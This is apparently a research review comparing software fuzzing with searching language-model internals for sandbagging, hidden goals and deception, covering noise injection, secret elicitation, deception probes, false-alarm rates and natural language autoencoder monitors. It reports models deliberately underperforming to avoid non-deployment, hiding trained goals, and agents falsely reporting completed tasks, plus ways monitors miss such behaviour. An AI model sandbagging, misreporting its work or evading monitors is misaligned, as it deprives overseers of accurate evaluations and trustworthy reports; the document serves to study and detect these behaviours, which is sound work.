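A small classifier given only these ratios distinguished sandbagging from normal behaviour 96% of the time on models left out of its training.

The largest ratio in the table, 10.29, is less impressive than it looks because the model started from such a low score. The science test is multiple choice, and the Phi-3 models were instructed to get the vast majority of questions wrong, so a model that obeyed would score well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, this model must have started below 10%. Noise that only made its answers random would have produced a ratio above 2.5 without recovering any knowledge. The school maths results are better evidence because the answers are free-form numbers, which are rarely guessed correctly.

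Tice and colleagues also tested a case in which nobody told the model to underperform. They asked Mistral Large to do its best on a maths test, but before reaching the questions it read a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well. Without noise, it got 66.6% of 30 problems right. Two of the noised versions got all 30. The model without noise had written in its reasoning that it would answer wrongly to stay under the limit, so anyone reading that reasoning would have caught it. The two perfect versions never mentioned the note. The noise may have disrupted the model's plan to underperform, or it may only have made the model pay less attention to the note.

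Noise also looked promising for detecting misaligned models. Tice and colleagues mention preliminary results from 2024 by Clymer, Juang and Field, who disturbed activations to find models that were faking good behaviour. The testers had pairs of models that behaved identically on the available inputs, and had to identify which model in each pair had been trained to misbehave on other inputs. Adding noise worked better than the other strategies they tried. This task is much easier than an open-ended search because the testers had a matched harmless model for comparison.

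The next test on sandbagging was harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to catch them. After the audit ended and everyone knew the answers, the researchers tried noise injection on the two sandbagging models, both based on Llama-3.3-70B. They used a form of weight noise that took less compute, and first checked that it reproduced the earlier results on models instructed to sandbag, where the improvement ratio was typically about 2.

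In the two trained models, the ratio averaged 1.094 (standard deviation 0.116) on tasks where the model was sandbagging and 1.038 (standard deviation 0.076) on tasks where it was performing normally. This difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.018) but not very useful for telling the two kinds of task apart. If both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen sandbagged task has a higher ratio than a randomly chosen normal one only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

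Taylor and colleagues then compared each ratio with how far the model's accuracy had fallen below the original Llama model's. The correlation was 0.74, and the trend was similar whether or not the prompt included the password that switched off the sandbagging. One model improved considerably under noise on two tests it was not meant to sandbag. Training seems to have accidentally damaged its performance on those tests, and noise seems to have partly reversed the damage. The method can therefore show where a model underperforms, but not whether the underperformance is strategic.

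The method is also slow. A sweep like the one by Tice and colleagues uses 100 noise sizes with five draws each, so the model has to take the whole test 500 times. That is practical for multiple-choice questions, but much less so for tasks in which the model works for hours with software tools.

### Why harmless models improve too

The improvements in harmless models are partly a statistical effect. The improvement ratio uses the best of many noisy results, which will usually beat the baseline even if noise doesn't help on average.

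Suppose a harmless model gets 60 out of 100 questions right. Ten of the questions are borderline, and it gets five of those right. Suppose also that noise turns each borderline answer into a coin flip and leaves the other 90 alone. On average, the noised model still scores 60. But over 500 runs, the chance that at least one run gets nine or ten of the borderline questions right, and so scores 64 or 65, is above 99%. The ratio of that best score to the original is about 1.07 or 1.08, and many of the ratios for normal models in these experiments are close to that. A searcher can remove much of this effect by choosing the best noise on one set of questions and measuring the improvement on another.

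But some improvements are real. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of ordinary models and found many changes that improved them. They defined the density of improvements as

*δ(m) = P(s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m)*,

the probability that random noise *ε* added to the weights *θ* raises the score *s* by at least *m*. In Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights, this probability rose with model size. On some tasks, most random changes helped. The noise had a *σ* of 0.001, well within the range that Tice and colleagues used, so their assumption that noise almost never improves an honest model looks doubtful for larger models. A change that improved one kind of task tended to make others worse.

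Gan and Isola use random noise as a training method. They make thousands of noised copies of a model, keep the 50 that do best on a small set of examples, and combine their answers to each new question by vote. With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 10.8% to 63.6%. Much of the gain comes from voting, and the single best copy is substantially less effective, so these figures overstate the improvement ratio an auditor would see.

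Gan and Isola considered whether their models had been sandbagging. They could rule out deliberate training to sandbag for one of the models that improved, the base version of OLMo-3-7B, because its developers have published its training data and methods. They also found that some improvement came from formatting. On a school maths test with Qwen2.5-3B, 19.0% of the answers became correct only because the original model had reached the right number but hadn't written it where the automatic marker looked. Another 12.3% became correct on problems that the original model had got wrong. An auditor who marks answers strictly could easily mistake a formatting habit for sandbagging.

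There is some doubt about whether the noise needs to be inside the model at all. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, left the weights and activations alone and changed only the logits, which are the scores the model gives to every possible next token. Each copy *i* of the model used

*ℓᵢ = ℓ + σεᵢ*,

where *ℓ* is the list of logits and *εᵢ* is a random list that stays the same for every token and every question. One copy might always lean slightly towards "therefore", another towards "wait". After the same selection and voting, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose from 63.3% to 81.3% with OLMo-3-7B, compared with 74.7% for noise in the weights.

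Dufour and colleagues explain that a small change *δ* to the weights shifts the logits by roughly *Jδ*, where *J* measures how sensitive each logit is to each weight. To a first approximation, then, adding noise to the weights is a complicated way of adding noise to the logits. They attribute the gains from weight noise to trying varied outputs, selecting the noisy copies that do well and voting. They conclude that the gains don't depend on useful structure near a model's weights, though such structure may still exist.

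This suggests an easy control for noise experiments, which is to repeat the search with noise on the logits alone, scaled to change the answers about as often as the internal noise does. If logit noise brings out the hidden ability equally well, the model was already close to showing it in its output, and the searcher could have found it without touching the internals. If internal noise does much better, that would support the fragility hypothesis. Dufour and colleagues ran their comparison on ordinary models, so it doesn't settle the question for sandbagging ones.

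### Results on secrets

Some of the most encouraging results on eliciting secrets come from simple tests with Qwen2.5-7B, an open chat model. In one, the prompt contained several worked multiple-choice questions in which a square marked the correct option. The last question had a square next to a wrong option, and the model usually picked that option. When asked why, it rarely mentioned the square. Adding noise to the activations at the seventh of its 28 layers made it mention the square more often. The researcher also ran the test without squares, and the noised model never mentioned them, so the noise is unlikely to have produced the word by chance.

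Noise also made Qwen more likely to tell a four-year-old that Santa is fictional. When Qwen was prompted to answer like a toddler who can't count, noise often restored correct arithmetic, but the noise helped less when Qwen reasoned step by step.

The same approach did badly on a more realistic target, a password-locked model that hid its ability to solve competition maths problems. Noise gave no improvement at a temperature of 0, where the model always chooses its most probable next token, and the best of 100 noise vectors gave only a small improvement at a temperature of 1, where it chooses more randomly. Training the model on the best answers it gave under noise didn't help to unlock it either. Tice and colleagues got a fivefold improvement from a password-locked model, but they added noise to the weights and used easier problems. The results are at least consistent with long answers being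 more fragile.

In a 2025 audit, researchers added noise to a model with a hidden goal and asked it questions such as what might explain its strange behaviour. At the best noise strength they tried, about 0.7% of its answers revealed the goal, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without noise.

If we take 0.15% as the rate without noise, the searcher needs about 143 answers on average to get one revealing answer with noise, and about 670 without. For a 95% chance of getting at least one, they need about 430 answers with noise and 2,000 without. A computer can easily generate either number, but someone has to pick out the revealing answer, and noise makes the other answers stranger. Suppose a reader wrongly flags 1% of ordinary answers. Without noise, they would flag nearly seven false leads for every real one. With noise, they would flag only 1.4, but if the added strangeness raised their error rate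 to 5%, they would again flag about seven, and noise would no longer give them an advantage.

Long gaps between finds are acceptable in fuzzing, even if they last days, because crashes can be detected automatically. A hit rate of 0.7% would be excellent for a fuzzer.

This audit was arguably an unfair test. The researchers had trained the model specifically not to reveal its goal, so it may have learned something like a reflex to avoid the subject. Adding noise is sometimes compared to getting the model drunk. Drunk people keep their reflexes but get worse at planning, so noise might work better on a model that keeps a secret by reasoning about what to say. The auditors also tried only one form of noise, which used the same random vector at every token in the middle layers. Still, developers routinely train models not to say certain things, so such reflexes may be common in real models too.

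Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a particular word, an instruction in the prompt written in a simple code, and the user's gender. A smaller language model, the auditor, tried to guess the secret from the trained model's answers to direct questions. For each secret, they tried many layers and noise sizes and used the best combination. They also tested sampling at a high temperature, and prefilling, in which the researcher writes the start of the model's reply ("My secret is:") and lets the model continue.

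| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| With answer under activation noise | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| With answer at high temperature | 1.6 | 23.0 | 59.8 |
| With prefilled answer | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |

The figures are percentages of correct guesses, except for the coded instruction, where they are similarity scores out of 100. Guessing the gender at random would give 50%.

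Activation noise was slightly worse than sampling at high temperature on all three secrets, and high temperature requires no access to the model's internals. The small gains came mostly from less coherent text that happened to contain clues, such as an emoji associated with one gender. Sometimes the disturbed model ignored the direct question and followed the coded instruction, which gave the secret away. None of this looks much like a concealment mechanism breaking. Prefilling worked far better on two of the secrets, and adding noise to it made results slightly worse on both.

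Cywiński and colleagues also trained their models to refuse direct questions about the secret, so the objection about reflexes applies here too. But prefilling easily got past the same training.

### Choosing directions less randomly

Since so much random noise is wasted, choosing the disturbances more carefully is an obvious improvement. In the Qwen experiments, the researcher also tried an algorithm that searches for the additions with the largest effect on later layers. These brought out truthful answers at a smaller size than was necessary with random noise. A later version of the algorithm found a vector that raised a password-locked DeepSeek Math model from 3% to 23% on competition problems. However, the algorithm's results can be more erratic than those of much larger random vectors.

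*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) explains how sandbagging works inside models trained to do it, which an auditor can use to design interventions that bring out the withheld ability. The paper warns that a bad actor could use the same explanation to train sandbagging that resists those interventions. Targeting a known mechanism should waste far less effort than adding random noise, but the auditor has to know what kind of concealment to expect and may miss concealment that works differently.

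## Recognising a find when nothing crashes

A crash is a convenient oracle because the operating system reports it and, as Manès and colleagues note, the fuzzer can detect it without any changes to the program. People also don't need to know what the program is for to recognise a crash as a fault, since it looks much the same in an MP3 player as in a tax calculator and is unlikely to be intended in either.

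A language model doesn't crash when it deceives someone, so a person searching its internals needs another oracle, meaning a way to tell that something has gone wrong. Nobody has one that is nearly as reliable or as easy to check as a crash. This is the most serious difference between fuzzing and internal search, although fuzzers also miss plenty of faults that don't cause a crash.

### Bugs that don't crash

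Heartbleed is probably the best-known silent bug. It was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many websites use, from 2012 until researchers discovered it in 2014. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short "heartbeat" message to check that their connection was still open. The message contained some data and a number giving the data's length, and the other computer sent the same data back. OpenSSL didn't check that the number matched the data. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 65,535, and receive that byte followed by about 64 kilobytes of whatever came next in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords and encryption keys.

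The server was usually reading memory that belonged to it, so the operating system did not stop the read. A fuzzer that checked only for crashes would have recorded a normal run.

AddressSanitizer, a widely used tool, makes this kind of error visible. When the tester compiles the program, AddressSanitizer adds a check before each memory access. While the program runs, it keeps a table of valid addresses and surrounds each block of memory with a forbidden zone. A large enough Heartbleed request makes OpenSSL read past the end of the block that holds the message and into the forbidden zone. The sanitizer then stops the program, and the fuzzer records a crash. According to Manès and colleagues, the checks slow programs down by 73% on average. They would also miss a smaller request that leaks old data from within the same block.

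AddressSanitizer contains no information about encryption or heartbeats. It relies on the rule that code should not read or write outside its allocated memory, which holds for nearly every program. There is no similarly general rule for detecting that a calculator has added two and two incorrectly.

Most fuzzing ignores errors of that kind. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) inspected 1,068 fuzz drivers, which are short pieces of code that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the functions under test. Of these drivers, which came from Google's OSS-Fuzz service for fuzzing open-source projects, 81.1% had no functional oracle, meaning that they didn't check whether the results were correct. Because OSS-Fuzz adds sanitizers by default, these drivers could still catch a bug like Heartbleed, but they would accept a wrong answer.

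### Checking an answer without knowing the right one

Testers can sometimes detect a wrong answer without knowing the correct one. Gopinath, Görz and Groce (2022) describe two kinds of oracle that do this in *Mutation Analysis*. One is the differential oracle, which runs two programs that should do the same job, such as two readers for the same file format, and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one program is wrong.

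A metamorphic oracle needs only one program. It checks whether related inputs produce outputs with a known relationship. For example, one driver that Qian and colleagues describe calculates a file's checksum (a short number for detecting changes in data) piece by piece, then calculates it again on the whole file at once. The two results should match, whatever the correct checksum is.

Testers can easily choose a bad relationship. For example, the order of attributes in an XML element has no meaning, but a program may write them out in the order it read them. A test that reorders the attributes and expects identical output would then report a bug that isn't there.

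Qian and colleagues used language models to write metamorphic checks for ten projects. About half of the resulting drivers were unusable, mostly because they crashed so often that the checks were probably wrong. The other half produced 1,528 distinct crashes, compared with two from the original drivers. Only 62 of these were memory errors. The remaining 1,466 were failed checks, and a person would have to examine them to find out how many were real bugs.

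### What counts as deception

A searcher who wants a functional oracle for deception first needs a definition. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. To do this, a model must represent a claim as false, aim to make someone believe it, and act on that aim.

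Each condition excludes something that could look suspicious in an internal search. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle gives a false date but doesn't represent it as false. A model writing a short story represents many of its sentences as false but isn't trying to make the reader believe them. A model's activations could also contain a plan to mislead a user that the model considered and rejected. An auditor would still want to know about that plan but shouldn't count it as deception.

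A model can also meet all three conditions without saying anything false. If it reports that nine tests passed so that the user will assume there were only nine, the false claim is that assumption.

A single run rarely shows whether a model meets these conditions. Acting on an aim means the model would have acted differently if it had expected another reaction from the listener, so showing that it acted on one requires evidence about situations that didn't occur.

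### Why examples are hard to label

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough reliably labelled examples of deception and honesty, especially to test whether a detector works.

It can be difficult to tell strategy from reflex. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes outside and plays. It may understand that whining makes its owner believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. One test is to see what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, reflex is the more likely explanation.

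The same question comes up with a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and decided whether to approve the loan. The training data favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which passed the monitor and still influenced the decision. The model may have been concealing information on purpose, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about certain people. Smith and colleagues think habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but say someone would have to investigate.

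Roleplay causes another difficulty. MASK, a widely used honesty test, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure and described its own "ramrod straight" posture. It seems to have treated the prompt as a request for fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it very often answered "an AI safety researcher".

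A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini drop its new identity after a prompt told it that it was Qwen, a different company's model. By contrast, telling it to stop roleplaying nearly always worked after a MASK prompt. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed Gemini's belief, in which case its answers about its identity were honest and researchers would be wrong to label them as lies.

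Labelling errors like these affect any test that uses the examples. If most of the "deceptive" examples are really fiction, a detector can get an excellent score by recognising fiction.

### Saying that a model believes something

These disputes are partly about what it means for a language model to believe something. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" is the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. On their version of this view, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behaviour.

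This works well for animals because we usually know what they want. If a hungry dog walks past a closed cupboard, it probably doesn't believe there is food inside. Beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so knowing two lets us estimate the third. With a language model, we are often unsure about both the beliefs and the desires. Actions are also less informative when a model only converses. If a person says a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it, the refusal reveals what they believe. When a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only two statements, and it may be unclear which one reflects what it believes.

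Some philosophers hold that having a belief requires an internal structure that represents its content, which would give a search of activations something to find. On Dennett's view, a model could believe something, or deceive someone, without a distinct internal state for it. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could use this pattern to predict its moves, but the program may contain nothing that represents "discovered attack", because each of these moves could come from a general search through possible positions. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work quite this way, but a model's deception could be similarly spread out. In that case, an internal search could fail even if the searcher had a perfect definition of deception.

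### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider several ways to get better examples. They find all of them useful but think none is sufficient.

The easiest way to label deception is to use the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. But if researchers take all their deceptive examples from such cases, they can't tell whether a detector has learned to recognise deception or only written talk about deception. They also label as honest any deception that the written reasoning doesn't reveal, which is the kind an internal search is most needed to find.

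Another option is to train a model to deceive. Ordinary training may only create a reflex, as Smith and colleagues suspect of some password-locked models. A more elaborate method is to train the model on documents from a fictional world in which some claim is true, so that it comes to believe the claim and can then lie about it. This doesn't always work, especially when the claim is implausible, so researchers still have to check what the model believes. If they also train it to hide the belief, they can't check by asking. It helps to choose a belief that affects other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender that changes the model's advice.

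Researchers can also study agents, which are models that take actions such as running code or sending emails. An agent's actions are better evidence of its beliefs than conversation alone. But in realistic tasks, an agent's misleading report can have many explanations, including carelessness and ambiguous instructions.

A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept this, but point out that we would need some trustworthy examples of strategic deception to test it. A developer deciding whether to delay a release because of the detector's alarm would reasonably want that evidence first.

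The most developed workaround avoids intent and looks for statements that the model believes are false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call these knowing falsehoods. They treat a model as believing a claim if at least one of the following is true:

- **Evidence in the conversation.** The text so far clearly supports the claim. For example, a tool has just reported that a file doesn't exist.
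- **Neutral questioning.** The model states the claim when there is no pressure to say otherwise, and contradicts it when there is.
- **Training.** The model did well on training data that it could only have learned by taking the claim to be true.

These rules make labelling much easier, but they classify some statements the model may have made in a roleplay as lies, and they don't cover deception by true statements.

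### Could these checks serve as sanitizers for models?

Neutral questioning is essentially a metamorphic check. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer and labelled the response deceptive if the model switched. This check doesn't require knowing the right answer.

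A similar check could apply to factual questions on any subject. A model's answer shouldn't depend on whether it represents itself as being watched, and an auditor could test this with thousands of automatically generated questions. This seems to be the closest available check to fuzzing with a functional oracle.

It would also raise false alarms. A hint that seems to come from an answer key is evidence about the answer, so a model that switches may be responding reasonably to that evidence. Answers can also differ by chance. If a model chooses one of two answers 90% of the time, two separate runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) even when nothing relevant has changed. The auditor therefore has to compare rates over many runs, whereas a fuzzer can usually rely on one crash.

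A metamorphic check misses any lie that the model tells in both versions. A model that denies its hidden goal to everyone gives consistent answers. A model that can recognise the test may also make its answers match. The auditor also has to guess what the deception depends on. If the model lies only when a particular competitor comes up, varying whether anyone is watching won't reveal it.

Differential checks work less well on models than on programs. Two programs that read the same file format should agree, but two honest models can give different advice or make different mistakes, so most disagreements mean very little. Models can also share a fault. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested several models developed in China on politically sensitive questions that these models often answer falsely. An auditor who could only compare such models with one another might see them give the same false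 answer.

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself is more promising, because the two share most of their training. This would show that the model's answers about, say, its own abilities had changed after an update, but not which version was honest.

For agents, a better option is to compare what the agent reports with a log of what it did. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this in simulated email, shopping and music apps. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of searches and deleted nothing, then told the user it had deleted all the eligible emails. In another, an agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment, so it wrote its own "return label" file, sent that instead, and reported success. It scored higher on task completion than an agent that admitted the problem.

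An automatic judge can catch both cases without assuming anything about what the agent believed. But the check works only when a log could show the report to be false, and it doesn't distinguish a lie from a careless summary. Zhang and colleagues say their labels record whether a report is misleading, not whether the agent meant to mislead.

None of these checks uses the model's internals. They are hard to apply to activations because different prompts almost always produce different activations. For instance, a check that the model's internal state is the same whether or not someone is watching would fail on nearly every comparison. An auditor would need a way to pick out the differences that matter, such as a probe for whether the model regards its own statement as true. Training that probe requires labelled examples, which brings back the original problem.

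Fuzzers can also use an oracle that learns what is normal. Gopinath and colleagues explain that such an oracle records relationships between a program's variables over many runs and reports runs that break them. A version for models would flag unusual activations. It would not need a definition of deception, but it would flag many harmless oddities, such as a prompt in a rare dialect, and miss deception that was common in the runs it learned from.

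A true sanitizer for models would need a rule about internal states that holds whatever the model is doing, as the rule about memory blocks does for programs. "Never state what you represent as false" is the best candidate so far, but a model harmlessly breaks it whenever it writes fiction or plays a character.

### How well current probes work

The usual oracle for an internal search is a probe trained on labelled examples. Researchers often summarise a probe's performance with its AUROC. For a deception probe, this is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

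#### Different probes for different lies

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a popular kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. Each probe was trained to distinguish the model's activations on the same factual statements after two different instructions, such as to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance.

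They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen using separate examples, reached 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

That last figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing how all of them did on the dataset. To check whether someone could choose a probe in advance, they generated new examples of each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, but was among the best three in only eight. So specialisation seems to help, though the categories people use for lies don't correspond closely to what the probes detect.

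The standard probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. When the model, playing a Boeing spokesperson, told the truth about a safety problem, the probe flagged the response as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have been reacting to the model departing from its role.

Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest did much better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain plenty of information for separating the labelled examples. A searcher who has examples of the right kind of deception can extract it easily, but someone looking for an unknown kind has no such examples.

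#### Larger and more varied training data

Hollinsworth and colleagues got stronger results with far more data. They trained several kinds of probe on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, including some probes that combine information from many layers and tokens. They tested the probes on agents given an ordinary task and secret instructions to also do something else. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared each probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

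The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two sets of agent tasks. The strongest language-model monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning got 0.977 and 0.976. The probes cost much less to run, and their SHADE-Arena scores were still improving with more training data. These results are good evidence that probes can detect sabotage in realistic-looking tasks that differ from their training data.

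On BashArena, general questions led to false positives in long tasks, so the researchers narrowed the test by asking whether the agent had acted "towards a hidden side task". They could do this because they knew what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

They also tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Because the same denial can be true from one model and false from another, no monitor could label it from the text alone. The probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on one trained to underperform at maths. A simpler method did about as well overall: asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies.

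Hollinsworth and colleagues investigated the low score and concluded that the probe was probably right and that the maths model may not have believed it had a hidden goal when they asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which supports this explanation. But such a probe is hard to test, because when it disagrees with the label, either could be wrong, and only further investigation can show which.

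#### Catching misleading reports

Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the labels from their app tasks. The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, close to the maximum of 1, but the share of runs it caught as a monitor depended on the threshold for raising an alarm. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless turns, the probe caught 18.9% of the runs with false claims. At 2%, it caught 56.8%, and at 5%, it caught all of them.

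These figures come from only 37 runs with false claims, so 56.8% means 21 runs. Given statistical uncertainty alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 71%. The probe also read the activations of a different model from the ones that made the claims. Gemini models produced the runs, and the researchers then fed the transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that. The result therefore shows that signs of a false report can be detected in the activations of a model reading the transcript, but it is only weak evidence about whether the model that wrote the report had a detectable intention to deceive.

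### When deception is rare

When deceptive cases are rare, even a 2% false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a company runs a hypothetical detector that catches 56.8% of deceptive cases and flags 2% of harmless ones. In a million cases, of which 100 are deceptive, it raises about 57 true alarms (100 × 0.568) and 19,998 false ones (999,900 × 0.02), so only about one alarm in 350 is real. At five minutes per alarm, the review takes nearly 1,700 hours, and the reviewers never see the other 43 deceptive cases.

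Changing the threshold doesn't help much. The table uses the three pairs of rates that Zhang and colleagues report, treating them as if they all applied to whole cases.

| False-positive rate | Share of deceptive cases caught | True alarms | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 19 | 9,999 | 1 in 530 |
| 2% | 56.8% | 57 | 19,998 | 1 in 353 |
| 5% | 100% | 100 | 49,995 | 1 in 501 |

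For half of its alarms to be real while it still caught 57 cases, the detector could flag only about one harmless case in 17,500. To be 95% confident that false alarms are this rare, a tester would need to run the detector on more than 50,000 harmless cases without a single false alarm.

The real probe would probably do worse than the hypothetical one. Zhang and colleagues measured false positives per turn but catches per run, and runs in their tests averaged 16 turns. If each turn of a harmless run had an independent 2% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would be 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. A million runs would then produce around 276,000 false alarms. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower the total, but it could still be far above 20,000.

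An alarm is much more likely to be real when deception is common. Under pressure in these tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misleading reports in about 25% of the runs that the judge could decide. At that rate, about nine in ten of the hypothetical detector's alarms would be real. A probe can therefore work well in a test designed to provoke deception and still be hard to use on ordinary traffic. Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false positives may be a problem in real deployments.

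A second detector could reduce the number of false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, running it on the 20,055 alarms would leave about 400 false ones and about 32 of the 57 deceptive cases that the first detector caught. A small team could review those, but the second detector would have discarded the other 25 deceptive cases. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, though, because a passage of fiction that sets off one probe may well set off another.

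Fuzzers can produce thousands of alarms too, but software handles most of the sorting. It can rerun each saved input to check that the program still crashes, then group the crashes by where the program stopped. Someone has to read the case behind each alarm about deception and decide what the model was doing.

In his December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey reports that tools for translating activations into text, such as natural language autoencoders, are becoming the basis of monitors that the company runs in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

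## Confirming that a suspicious internal state is what it seems

An analyst can check that a crash is real by running the program on the saved input again. Rerunning the prompt that produced a suspicious internal state will also give nearly the same activations, but this only confirms that the state occurs. If a tool has described the state as an intention to deceive, rerunning the prompt doesn't show whether the description is right.

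### What happens after a crash

Suppose a fuzzer crashes the invented file-reading program with a file that contains M, 2, −1 and then 50 bytes of text. The analyst would typically do the following:

1. Run the program on the file again to check that it still crashes.
2. Delete bytes for as long as the crash remains. Only M, 2, −1 are left, so the text was irrelevant.
3. Group this crash with others that have the same cause, such as those from files with lengths of −2 and −100.
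4. Trace the fault. The program stops at the copying instruction, but the programmer's mistake was failing to check the length.
5. Add the check and run the saved file again. If the program no longer crashes, the fix has worked for that file. (A careless fix that rejected only −1 would also pass, so it helps to rerun the whole group.)

Confirming that a suspicious internal state is what it seems can take a lot of work. Bazalii and Fleischer (2025) point out in *Orion* that a program may crash far from the defect, because corrupted data can travel through the program before anything visibly fails. One defect can also cause crashes that look different. For example, a program that releases memory but keeps its address may later crash by using that memory or by releasing it again.

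Other crashes come from the fuzz driver, or harness. If the harness skips a setup step, the function may crash even though it has no bug. Orion uses language models to write harnesses. It handled the setup requirements correctly only 67.7% of the time on Bazalii and Fleischer's benchmark.

Still, an analyst can check most of these steps by running the program, whereas checking a suspicious internal state requires less direct tests. Researchers have tried most of these tests on natural language autoencoders.

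### How a natural language autoencoder learns

The verbaliser in a natural language autoencoder is the copy of the model that writes about an activation, and the reconstructor is the copy that works from the text. The verbaliser receives the activation *h* in a slot of its prompt where a word would normally go. If it writes the text *z*, the reconstructor produces the list of numbers *r(z)*, and training tries to minimise the reconstruction loss,

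*L = E‖h − r(z)‖²*,

which is the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several texts about an activation, and training makes the texts that led to better reconstructions more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as 1 − *L*/*V*, where *V* is the loss from always guessing the average activation. If *V* is 0.4 and *L* is 0.1, the score is 75%.

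Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries for the first stage of training. It read passages cut off at a random point and listed what a language model would probably be using to predict the next word. It never saw the activations, so the summaries were guesses based on the text. After this stage, the autoencoders scored 30% to 40%, about half their final score.

### Why a false text can reconstruct an activation

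The loss compares two lists of numbers and doesn't measure whether the text is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* distinguishes identifying a state from explaining what it does. Suppose a text reads: "This state is active on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to locate the state. If so, the verbaliser could replace the second half with a false claim about the state's purpose, and the loss would barely increase.

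*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves more generally that no reconstruction score can rule out a consistent swap of word meanings. If the verbaliser swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing, every reconstruction and the loss stay the same, but a person reading the text gets the opposite message.

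Evidence on whether such private codes develop in practice is mixed. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled them and translated them into French, the scores fell only slightly, which suggests that their reconstructor relied mostly on the words' ordinary meaning. But Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial datasets.

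True statements can also go unrewarded. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows this for activations of length one. The lowest possible loss is 2 − 2‖*μ*‖, where *μ* is the average of all the activations that fit an explanation. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, the average is zero and the loss is 2. A text that correctly narrows it down to "north or south" still has a loss of 2, because the average of north and south is also zero.

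A variant called Flow-NLA is designed to reward this kind of information. Its reconstructor receives the text and a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise, which is easier if the text rules out east and west. In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept substantial gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims, but its training still doesn't check claims against the source text.

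### Checking explanations against known facts

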